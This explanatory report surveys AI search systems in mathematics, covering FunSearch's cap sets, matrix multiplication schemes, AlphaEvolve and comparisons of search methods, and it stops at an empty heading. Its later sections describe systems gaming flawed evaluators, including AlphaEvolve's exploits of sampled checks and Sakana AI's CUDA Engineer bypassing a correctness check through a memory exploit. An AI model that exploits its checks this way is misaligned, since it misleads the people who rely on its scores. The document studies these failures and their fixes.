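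Davis is right that FunSearch did not solve the cap set problem, which remains open. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that their lower bound is still far from the upper bound. Davis adds that the mathematician Terence Tao, who once called cap sets perhaps his favourite open question, mainly wanted to know whether a cap set can fill a constant share of all points in high dimensions. An upper bound of 3^*n*/*n* had ruled this out in 1995, though Davis credits Ellenberg and Gijswijt's 2017 result, which showed that the growth constant is less than 3. FunSearch didn't bear on either question.

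The sample prompt that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published begins with the words "Finds large cap sets", and its comments describe the function as deciding which elements to add to the cap set. Davis's most striking claim, that nobody tells the language model what problem it is working on, is therefore wrong as stated. He is right that the model is not given the skeleton, because FunSearch removes it from the prompt.

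The researchers partly agree with him. They believe the model makes little use of the context and mainly supplies varied, valid programs with occasional good ideas. They could have tested this by removing every mention of cap sets from the prompt, but their published ablations don't include such a run.

Davis also argues that FunSearch's success provides no evidence about the model's mathematical ability, and points to how well random edits did. But he reports figures from FunSearch co-author Pawan Kumar that show how much the model helped. In the best run on the 3,003-string problem, the starting function fell 1,161 strings short. The shortfall dropped to 468 after 840 calls to the model and to 75 after 88,548, and the set was complete after 1,732,100. Random edits needed more than a million programs to get within 800 strings of the full set.

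The model clearly contributed useful information, though this may have been about how people write functions rather than about cap sets. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the model did not produce a winning function straight away and that the loop had to run millions of times.

Researchers also disagree about why FunSearch works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that it searches, "in a loose sense", for objects with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning those a very short program can produce. Davis replies that about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every collection. That program would never finish in practice. His objection is a good one against the technical term, which ignores running time, but weaker against the underlying idea, because FunSearch's time limit excludes such programs. Davis also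 sees no evidence that the language model tends to write short code, though FunSearch's own selection rule favours shorter programs anyway.

He was also surprised by how simple the skeleton was, and suggested priorities that take account of the points already chosen. The researchers had tried something similar, and report in their supplement that letting programs use the current state of the set in a more sophisticated way had not given better results so far.

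Davis asked which other problems the team had tried, in case the paper reported only the successes. The published paper doesn't answer this, though it mentions job scheduling as another use without reporting scores for it. He also asked whether they had tried reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind AlphaZero and AlphaDev. Alhussein Fawzi, another co-author, replied that they had first used it to search for the objects directly, but it did not scale to large problems. They had not tried reinforcement learning on priority functions.

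The discovery of the symmetry impressed Davis most, and it depended on FunSearch writing readable code. He gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit for it. But the paper's list of contributions names Kumar, Matej Balog and Ellenberg for the analysis of admissible sets, so Ellenberg shares the human credit with others. The figure also seems too high because without the program, the researchers would have had no symmetry to notice.

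Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when a problem has a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a skeleton with one part left to improve. Davis suspects that it works only under these conditions. He saw essentially no reason to expect it to help with "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges", as DeepMind had predicted it would, and called it one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics.

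Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, give some evidence against that last judgement. They rebuilt FunSearch so that mathematicians can use it without expertise in machine learning or access to large computers. A user changes a small piece of Python code and chooses a commercial language model. They tested it on three problems and report that it learned in both combinatorics and number theory, sometimes finding principles that also worked beyond the original problem. Ellenberg helped to create the first version, so this is not independent confirmation, but it does show that the method is not confined to DeepMind's computers or its four published problems. The new version still needs a problem that a program can score, so Davis's point about its limits still applies.

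### Later cap set records

Other researchers have since beaten FunSearch's bound for high dimensions. *X-evolve* (2025) describes another search that uses a language model. This search matched FunSearch's sets of 3,003 and 237,984 strings, then found a set of 1,270,863 strings of 27 digits, which raised the bound slightly to 2.2203. It relied on the symmetry that people had noticed in FunSearch's program.

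Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that no cap set gives the exact growth constant through repeated products with itself. From any cap set, they construct another in a higher dimension with a slightly better growth rate. A search for finite cap sets can therefore keep improving the bound but never reach the exact constant. Their construction isn't a practical way to set a record, since it would improve the bound of 2.2203 only in the 452nd decimal place.

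A much larger gain came from a new mathematical construction. In the unrefereed preprint *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) claims a bound of 2.2292 and cites a bound of 2.22175 announced by Eric Naslund.

| Lower bound | Year | Who or what found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2173 | 2004 | Edel |
| 2.2180 | 2022 | Tyrrell |
| 2.2184 | 2023 | FunSearch |
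| 2.2202 | 2023 | FunSearch, restricted to symmetric sets |
| 2.2203 | 2025 | *X-evolve* |
| 2.2292 | 2026 | Lu (unrefereed) |

Lu's bound is the current claim to the record. If the proof is correct, it improves on *X-evolve* by about four times as much as FunSearch improved on Tyrrell. The construction nests copies of itself, adding 1,000 dimensions at each level, and exact integer calculations certify the final bound. The construction also uses FunSearch's 512-point set, which did not improve the bound in 2023. Lu deletes the first digit of every point, which makes some points coincide, and builds on the 160 strings that come from two different points. It is less clear whether anyone has found a cap set with more than 512 points in dimension 8.

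## What happens to discovery when the bounds are tightened or loosened?

Each program described so far ran under one set of limits, so its results can't show what it would have found under others. Some researchers have changed the limits, such as the rules of a game, the numbers an algorithm may contain, or the part of a program that a language model may rewrite. Most also changed something else, such as the training data, the computing budget or the hints in the prompt, which makes the comparisons harder to interpret.

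### Go with and without human games

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a player that had the same kind of network but learned from human games on the KGS server. The human-trained player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero was learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

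The result is good evidence that predicting human moves and winning games are different skills, but weaker evidence that human knowledge limits discovery. Both players could make any legal move and won by the same rules, so they had the same bounds on expression and score. But they trained on different positions, and one network learned to predict people's moves while the other learned to predict the choices of its own search.

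AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master is closer to a fair test, since Master also improved through self-play after starting from human games. But Master used hand-designed inputs and rollouts, so its initial training on human games may not explain the loss. In the 2016 version of AlphaGo, priors from human games had helped the search.

### Chess under altered rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, each with one small rule change. Three variants take moves away, for example by banning castling, a combined king and rook move that usually brings the king to safety. Five add moves, such as letting pawns step sideways or players capture their own pieces. The ninth changes only the scoring, counting stalemate, normally a draw, as a win for the player who forces it.

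Changing the rules of chess produced new tactical and strategic patterns. The relative values of the pieces differed between variants, and some variants produced fewer draws than standard chess. Removing a move can create ideas as well as eliminate them. Without castling, for instance, both players need another way to protect their kings, and attacks that castling would have stopped become worth trying.

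We can't tell from these experiments whether narrower or wider rules are better for discovery, because we have no common scale for comparing a good plan in one game with a good plan in another. Novelty is also easier in a new variant. People have recorded chess games for centuries, but almost any good plan in a game where pawns can move sideways will be absent from those records.

### Multiplying four-by-four matrices

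Matrix multiplication allows a sharper comparison, because everyone is trying to lower the same count. Take two 2×2 matrices, one with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the other with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The school method multiplies them with eight products of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- m2 = (c + d)e
- m3 = a(f − h)
- m4 = d(g − e)
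- m5 = (a + b)h
- m6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- m7 = (b − d)(g + h)

Sums and differences of these products give the four entries of the answer:

- top left: m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
- top right: m3 + m5
- bottom left: m2 + m4
- bottom right: m1 − m2 + m3 + m6

The top right entry, for example, is af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, as it should be.

Strassen's method never swaps the order of two factors, so it still works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices then takes seven block products, each requiring seven ordinary products, for 49 in total, compared with 64 for the standard method. Larger matrices can be split in the same way, so saving even one product in the 4×4 case reduces the computation needed to multiply very large matrices.

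A matrix multiplication scheme can be written as a list of products. Each product multiplies a weighted combination of entries from the first matrix by one from the second, and contributes to some entries of the answer. For 4×4 matrices, each product takes 48 coefficients, 16 for each of the two matrices and 16 for the answer. The values allowed for these coefficients limit which schemes can be expressed.

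DeepMind's AlphaTensor, described in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi et al., 2022), adapted AlphaZero to this problem. It played a one-player game in which each move added one product and the goal was to complete a correct scheme in as few moves as possible. In ordinary arithmetic, it could use only the coefficients −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which still allows 5^48 (about 3.6 × 10^33) coefficient lists for a single product. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the only coefficients are 0 and 1, so there are 2^48 (about 2.8 × 10^14) lists.

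AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 products modulo 2 but did not improve on 49 in ordinary arithmetic. The smaller space was easier to search, but it also contained solutions that don't work in ordinary arithmetic. For a simpler example, suppose we want to compute a² + b² with a single product of two combinations of a and b. This is impossible with real coefficients. It works modulo 2 because (a + b)(a + b) = a² + 2ab + b², and the middle term vanishes. It also works with complex numbers, because (a + ib)(a − ib) = a² + b².

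Any scheme with whole-number coefficients also works modulo 2, since we can replace each coefficient with its remainder. But a scheme that is correct modulo 2 often fails in ordinary arithmetic, because it may leave unwanted terms such as 2ab. AlphaTensor's scheme with 47 multiplications therefore didn't replace Strassen's with 49 for most purposes.

In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, found a scheme with 48 products that uses complex numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) presents it as the first improvement on Strassen's count in this setting in 56 years. AlphaTensor could not have found this scheme however long it ran, because the five coefficients it could use include neither fractions nor i, the square root of −1.

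Complex numbers turned out not to be necessary. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon transformed AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with 48 products that has only rational coefficients and works in any system where one can divide by 2. Complex numbers may have made the scheme easier to find, but AlphaEvolve also used a different search method and newer language models, so its success can't be attributed to the wider choice of coefficients alone.

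The matrix entries can also be restricted. If the order of multiplication never matters, as with ordinary numbers, a method Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs only 46 products. It fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can't be applied to blocks as Strassen's can.

| Products for 4×4 | Where the scheme works | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49 | Any coefficients, and blocks | Strassen, 1969 |
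| 46 | Numbers only, not blocks | Waksman, 1970 |
| 47 | Modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 48 | Complex numbers | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 48 | Wherever one can divide by 2 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 |

As of mid-2025, the best counts that also work for blocks were therefore 47 modulo 2 and 48 for rational, real or complex numbers.

Mathematicians also beat AlphaTensor with other methods. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications from 98 to 96, and Kauers and Moosbauer got it to 95 within days. In *Flip graphs with symmetry and new matrix multiplication schemes* (2025), Moosbauer and Poole then found a scheme with 93 multiplications that works with any kind of number. They searched by random walks from one correct scheme to another, using only schemes with a particular symmetry. This excluded most correct schemes but kept some very good ones, much as restricting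 the search to symmetric sets had done in FunSearch's work on cap sets.

### AlphaEvolve as a wider FunSearch

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop but relaxes nearly every limit on it. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this comparison from the original AlphaEvolve announcement.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
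| What it changes | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest available |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs only | Detailed context and feedback |
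| Score | One measure | Can be several |

Because all of these changed together, AlphaEvolve's results can't show which change mattered. For example, AlphaEvolve may need fewer samples because its stronger models write better programs, but each program can also do far more searching of its own.

Georgiev and colleagues relied heavily on what they call search mode, in which each program is itself a search method. The evaluator runs each program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Later programs can continue from the best object found so far, so the final result often comes from a chain of specialised methods. These programs can be hard to interpret, even though the object they found is easy to inspect.

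In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve writes a program that should solve a problem for every size. The evaluator tests it on a range of sizes, and researchers hope the program will express a pattern that people can then prove.

Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most, improved several and fell short on others. Because they also report the failures, their paper is a better guide to what such a search can do than a list of records. They say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and that traditional computational or theoretical methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

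One success concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The goal is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, with arithmetic modulo a prime p, the whole space has p³ points. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set of p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which is 53 of the 125 points when p = 5. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the smaller terms.

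Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, produced proofs for such constructions. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it themselves. They also found that AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set matched a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the space, although nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper describing that set.

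Such cases support their view that AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has had the time to look for it. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Limits that helped

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve generalised better when it was given less information. When they wanted a program that would work for every size, they often showed it earlier solutions only for small sizes. They suggest that this restriction encourages more fundamental ideas. A program can improve its score on many large examples by treating them as special cases, but a general rule helps more when there are only a few small ones. This is a useful observation from experience with several problems, though the effect was not measured.

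How candidates are scored can also affect a search. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. The obvious score counts the touching pairs, but it doesn't improve when two cylinders move closer without touching. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful. The same final arrangements counted as solutions under both scores, but the distances gave the search more information along the way.

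*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) is the most direct test of a narrower program. In it, a language model writes only three operations, which create a starting arrangement, improve it and disturb it. A fixed procedure written by people then repeatedly disturbs and improves the best arrangement, and keeps the result if it is at least as good.

They tested this on packing regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The table gives the side length of the larger hexagon, so lower numbers are better.

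| Method | 11 hexagons | 12 hexagons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best earlier human packing | 3.9434 | 4.0000 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 | 3.9419 |
| General mathematical solvers | 3.9249 | 3.9417 |
| Same evolutionary system, free-form program | 3.9296 | Hexagons overlapped |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 | 3.9416 |

The free-form program and ImprovEvolve used the same evolutionary settings and time limits, so their comparison is much more informative than the others. ImprovEvolve's program evolved only on 11 hexagons but also set records for 12, 15 and 16, although with a larger computing budget. The free-form program produced overlapping hexagons when run on larger numbers of them.

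The fixed procedure may have helped as much as the restriction. It called the disturb and improve operations up to 165 times in each evaluation for 11 hexagons, while the free-form program had to organise its own search in one call. The packings for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons set records only after an expert edited the program. On another problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, ImprovEvolve reached 0.9512 without human help, below AlphaEvolve's 0.96102. It passed that figure only after people adapted its program to start from AlphaEvolve's solution.

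### A limit that hurt

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) loosened a mathematical limit while keeping the budget fixed. The problem, known as the uncertainty inequality, was to lower an upper bound on a constant in Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve, working on the usual form of the problem, had lowered the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues ran three other methods on the problem, with a budget of $20 for each. The first, ShinkaEvolve, is an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve. The second is much simpler: it asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The third shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those with good scores. All three reached 0.3521.

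The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement of 0.0039 over the earlier limit and about twenty times what AlphaEvolve had gained under the original formulation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the larger class from that of easier optimisation, but it does show that the original formulation, which people had chosen and none of the programs could change, was limiting very different search methods to a similar degree.

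The choice of search method mattered less on most of the other problems too. Across nine problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, the independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the method that reused earlier programs did so on six, though ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size, was an important exception. AlphaEvolve had found 593, while ShinkaEvolve found 402 and both simple methods found 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its lead may not come from its search method.

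Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined how many tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, evolutionary search uses. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so generating one new program takes about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt. Comparisons that allow each method the same number of programs therefore let evolution use many more tokens.

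Oved and colleagues replayed 600 logged runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks. They matched the token budgets and removed programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring. Evolution's advantage over independent attempts was then 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23 to 28 per cent. The task in that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, and finding a good arrangement seems to benefit from many rounds of editing. The token budgets also favoured independent attempts somewhat, because they had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still making progress.

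### Cheap searches and weak records

Some 2026 projects set records at very low cost, but a record is weak evidence of how good a search method is if nobody had tried hard to set the previous one. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) is an especially clear example. The task is to pack a given number of circles, of any sizes, into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Sander's program beat ten records, for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, using $27.72 of language model calls.

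The evolutionary search started from an ordinary solver that had already beaten all ten records before the first call. Later programs improved the results, but the starting solver accounted for roughly three quarters of the total gain over the old records. Some of those records were also weak. The old total was 5.164 for 101 circles but only 5.055 for 102, so anyone could have beaten the second record by adding a tiny circle in a gap in the packing of 101. The new packings are valid, but beating these records is poor evidence that evolution was needed to find them.

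In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for three of their results. They looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, where no three rows and three columns have ones in all nine cells where they cross. For an 11-by-21 grid, they found an arrangement with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that more is impossible, so 116 is the maximum. The team settled two other sizes in the same way, for under $30 each.

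They also published lower bounds for 41 other sizes. They know of no earlier explicit bounds for these sizes, so any valid grid would have been new. Their search found the best possible grid for only four of seven sizes with known answers, which suggests that some of the 41 bounds are too low. People learned less from the programs than from FunSearch's best ones. Of the seven programs that reached a known or newly settled optimum, two did little more than print a finished grid.

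*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine problems. The two systems ran under different conditions, so this doesn't show which search is better. CodeEvolve also beat two other open-source systems on six of nine problems when all three ran with matched settings and budgets.

### What human advice adds

People often give a program information that is easy to overlook when the program gets the credit. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on a circle-packing problem with its usual prompt, which includes the best known result and several expert suggestions. All three runs reached the published result. With a prompt containing minimal knowledge of the problem, only one run in three did. The test was small, but it shows how easily a better prompt could be mistaken for a better search method.

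Simply telling AlphaEvolve that a result is possible can help it find that result. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for small Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. In a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but gave it no construction. For q = 10,201, ignoring constants, that means leaving out about 1.03 million points instead of 94,000, so the first sets were far from the best. After the hint, AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the stated size.

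In *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families*, Baek, Won and Kim (2026) ran a more carefully controlled test of advice. These codes protect quantum information from errors with the help of entangled particles that the sender and receiver share in advance. The researchers gave a language model one of three kinds of advice, or none. In each case they compared seven programs the model wrote independently with seven it wrote one after another, seeing the earlier programs and their scores. They repeated every comparison ten times.

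Scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores for programs that found codes more often and earlier. When the advice concerned how to change a candidate and when to restart, feedback raised the average score from 0.146 to 0.349, and the score rose in all ten comparisons. The selected programs also worked better on longer codes that were not used to develop them. Their success rate rose from 13.4 to 62.5 per cent at length 13 and from 0.9 to 33.4 per cent at length 15.

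Feedback had no clear effect without advice, or with advice only on how to represent the codes. With advice about the scoring function, both methods scored near zero, at 0.016 and 0.015. Independent programs without advice must have averaged at least 0.067, because the programs with feedback scored 0.067 less and no score can be negative. So the scoring advice seems to have made the search worse.

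The successful advice also made independent attempts almost identical. Of 70 such programs, 69 behaved identically during training. With feedback, the model kept the suggested moves but added changes nobody had asked for. In nine of the ten selected programs, it added a new term to the function that guides the search. The advice gave the search a good starting point, and feedback helped it improve from there. Baek and colleagues tested only one team's advice and one language model. Feedback cost an estimated 1.31 times as much, and they did not compare the methods at equal cost.

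In the same project, researchers turned the search's output into a broader result. AlphaEvolve found individual codes, and the researchers directed a language model to look for a pattern in them. The language model drafted a general construction and a proof, which the researchers revised and checked. The construction, together with a standard way to extend it, settled 54 open entries in a published table of codes.

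This work can take much longer than the few hours that Georgiev and colleagues needed to set up an average problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide the system to valid solutions. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, revised his tests and scoring over about ten runs for each of three problems, and his experiments produced conjectures rather than proofs. In one revision, he relabeled the same example at random several times and counted only the worst or nearly the worst score, so that a program couldn't succeed by relying on arbitrary labels.

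### General models on open problems

General language models can also attempt open problems without an evolutionary loop, a starting program or a skeleton. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Answers had to be formulas or objects that a computer could check, but the models had great freedom in how to reach them. Each model attempted most problems only once.

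The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its Max setting, solved 13 problems. Seven were among the ten with known answers, and six were among the 103 unsolved ones. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved three of the same six. One of the results is a formula for an integral whose value people had known only numerically:

I₀ = Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π ≈ 1.77425

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the numerical value to 140 digits, and the paper also gives a derivation.

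Four of the six results are formulas like this one, and the other two improve on published bounds. The automatic test checks the formulas against at most 20 digits. A match makes a formula very likely to be correct but doesn't prove it, though experts have verified all six results. The test also needed limits on the form of the answers. With different settings, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that matched the required numbers but used forbidden methods, such as numerical integration in place of a formula.

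These results show that a general model can sometimes make a discovery without the specialised loop used in FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. We can't conclude from them that the looser arrangement is better, because the models were newer and the problems were different. A model that solves 6 of 103 problems with one attempt at each might solve more with repeated attempts and feedback, or it might repeat the same mistakes.

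Wang and colleagues also list much larger claims from 2026. They credit Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. They also credit an internal version of OpenAI's Astra with ten advances on long-standing problems. For these claims, they cite a social-media post and a company publication. A counterexample given as explicit formulas is easy to check with computer algebra, whoever announces it, but a long proof needs expert review or a formal version that a program such as Lean can check.

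## Does a formal boundary keep the search to what its designers meant?

A formal domain has exact rules, but the search follows only the evaluator that people wrote. If the evaluator doesn't match the rules, the search may find a way to score well without doing what the designers meant.

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 mathematical problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. One such flaw was an evaluator that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

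### Gaps between the test points

Suppose the task is to find a function f that is never negative between 0 and 4 and has the smallest possible area under it. The best answer is f(x) = 0, with an area of 0. A computer can't test infinitely many values of x one at a time, so the evaluator tests only 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Now consider

f(x) = −sin²(πx)

This function is 0 at every whole number, so it passes all five tests. It is negative everywhere else, and its area of −2 beats the true optimum. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives an area of −2,000. A search that keeps whatever scores best will keep functions like this if it finds them.

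More test points don't solve the problem. If the evaluator tests every tenth of a unit, −sin²(10πx) passes and again has an area of −2. The evaluator also has to limit how far f can fall between test points, for example by allowing only functions whose slope stays between −2 and 2. Every x is within 0.05 of a test point, so f can be at most 0.1 lower there than at the nearest test point. An evaluator that requires f to be at least 0.1 at every test point then guarantees that f is never negative, but it also rejects the correct answer, f(x) = 0.

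Another option is to allow only functions made of straight segments that join at whole numbers. The lowest point of such a function is always at a whole number, so the original five tests are enough. This closes the loophole by restricting which functions can be expressed, without changing the evaluator.

### Impossible scores

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried had a similar weakness. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas from a limited number of sample values. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. The researchers say that if they tried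 again, they would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, because a computer can calculate their overlaps exactly.

Another problem had a loophole in how the evaluator joined up correct results. The problem asks how few triangles (sets of three points that are all linked to each other) a large network can have, given the share of possible links it contains. A network with half of all possible links can have almost no triangles, but with two thirds of the links, at least 2/9 of all triples must be triangles. AlphaEvolve submitted 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links, joined the points with straight lines, and gave a higher score for a smaller area under them.

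The true curve bulges upwards between the points for one half and two thirds. Halfway between them, at 7/12 of the links, the real minimum is about 0.119, but a straight line gives 1/9, or about 0.111, so the evaluator gave credit for networks that can't exist. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and its total area was smaller than the proven minimum.

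Georgiev and colleagues fixed this with a more cautious way of filling the gaps. Removing links never creates triangles, and adding links raises the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of links. Each submitted network therefore sets an upper limit on the minimum share of triangles at every other density, and the new evaluator used the lowest of these limits. If the only submitted networks had densities of one half and two thirds, it would give 0.222 at 7/12 instead of 0.111. AlphaEvolve could improve that figure only by submitting a better network, and with this evaluator it converged to the correct curve.

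Terence Tao, one of the researchers, calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). His example is a search for a convex polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four others. The evaluator counted distances as equal if they matched to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place. The published version of the experiment divides the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which penalizes crowding the vertices together. With that score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equally far from three others, but none with four.

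In all these cases the bound on score failed. The mathematical definitions were exact, but the evaluator used an approximation to them.

### Stricter evaluators and their cost

Rounding is a common source of such approximations. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0. Arithmetic with exact fractions gives 1, but takes longer. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator they call "leaky", which used ordinary arithmetic, with a slower one that used exact fractions.

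An approximate test can be safe if a theorem shows that the remaining error does not matter. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 balls for the 11-dimensional kissing problem contained tiny overlaps because computers store positions with limited precision. The overlaps totaled less than about 10^−20, which was small enough for the researchers to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

A cautious evaluator can understate a result, as happened with the moving sofa problem. The problem is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor, and AlphaEvolve worked on a three-dimensional version with two turns. A shape might fit at every recorded moment and still pass through a wall in between, so the evaluator counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, while the researchers estimate the true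 volume at 1.84. Even the guaranteed volume is larger than the 1.77 estimated for the best earlier design.

Bérczi tightened an evaluator before any program was known to have exploited it. The programs had to reconstruct a network from copies that each lacked one point. At first the evaluator compared networks by a fingerprint based on each point's neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. But different networks can share a fingerprint. For example, a ring of six points has the same fingerprint as two separate triangles, because every point in both has exactly two neighbours. A program could have matched fingerprints without reconstructing the right network, so Bérczi switched to exact comparison. AlphaEvolve then found a program that reconstructed all 896 planar networks (those that can be drawn without crossing links) in the test set.

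### Correct results on too few cases

An evaluator can be exact for every case it tests and still leave out cases that matter. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n-by-n grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator scored only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the smallest possible number of rectangles for all perfect squares, n + 2√n − 3, which is 2,112 when n = 2,025. Its results were inconsistent for other values of n, which the evaluator did not score.

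In another experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of N numbers that produce few distinct sums and few distinct products in arithmetic modulo a prime near one billion. The standard construction produces about N^(3/2) of them, and AlphaEvolve found sets that produce slightly fewer. The general question, however, concerns very large sets. After analysing the program, the researchers concluded that the improvement arose because the sets were relatively small, at about 32,000 numbers each, and would become negligible as the sets grew.

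### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Loopholes can also lead to mistaken public claims. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed its kernels could make common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers tested the published code, and one reported that a kernel with a very large claimed speed-up was slower than the standard version.

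Sakana AI then said in a correction that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, made its tests stricter and said it would revise its paper and results.

A flaw of this kind can arise if the evaluator calculates the right answer first and leaves it in memory. A kernel that does almost no work may then receive the same memory for its output, so the check compares the right answer with itself. The kernel also runs very fast because it does so little, so the evaluator reports an enormous speed-up. The score is then wrong because the candidate has access to memory that should belong only to the test.

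Unlike AlphaDev's short sorting routines, a kernel that handles large tables of numbers has far too many possible inputs for a complete set of tests.

### An unexpected score that was right

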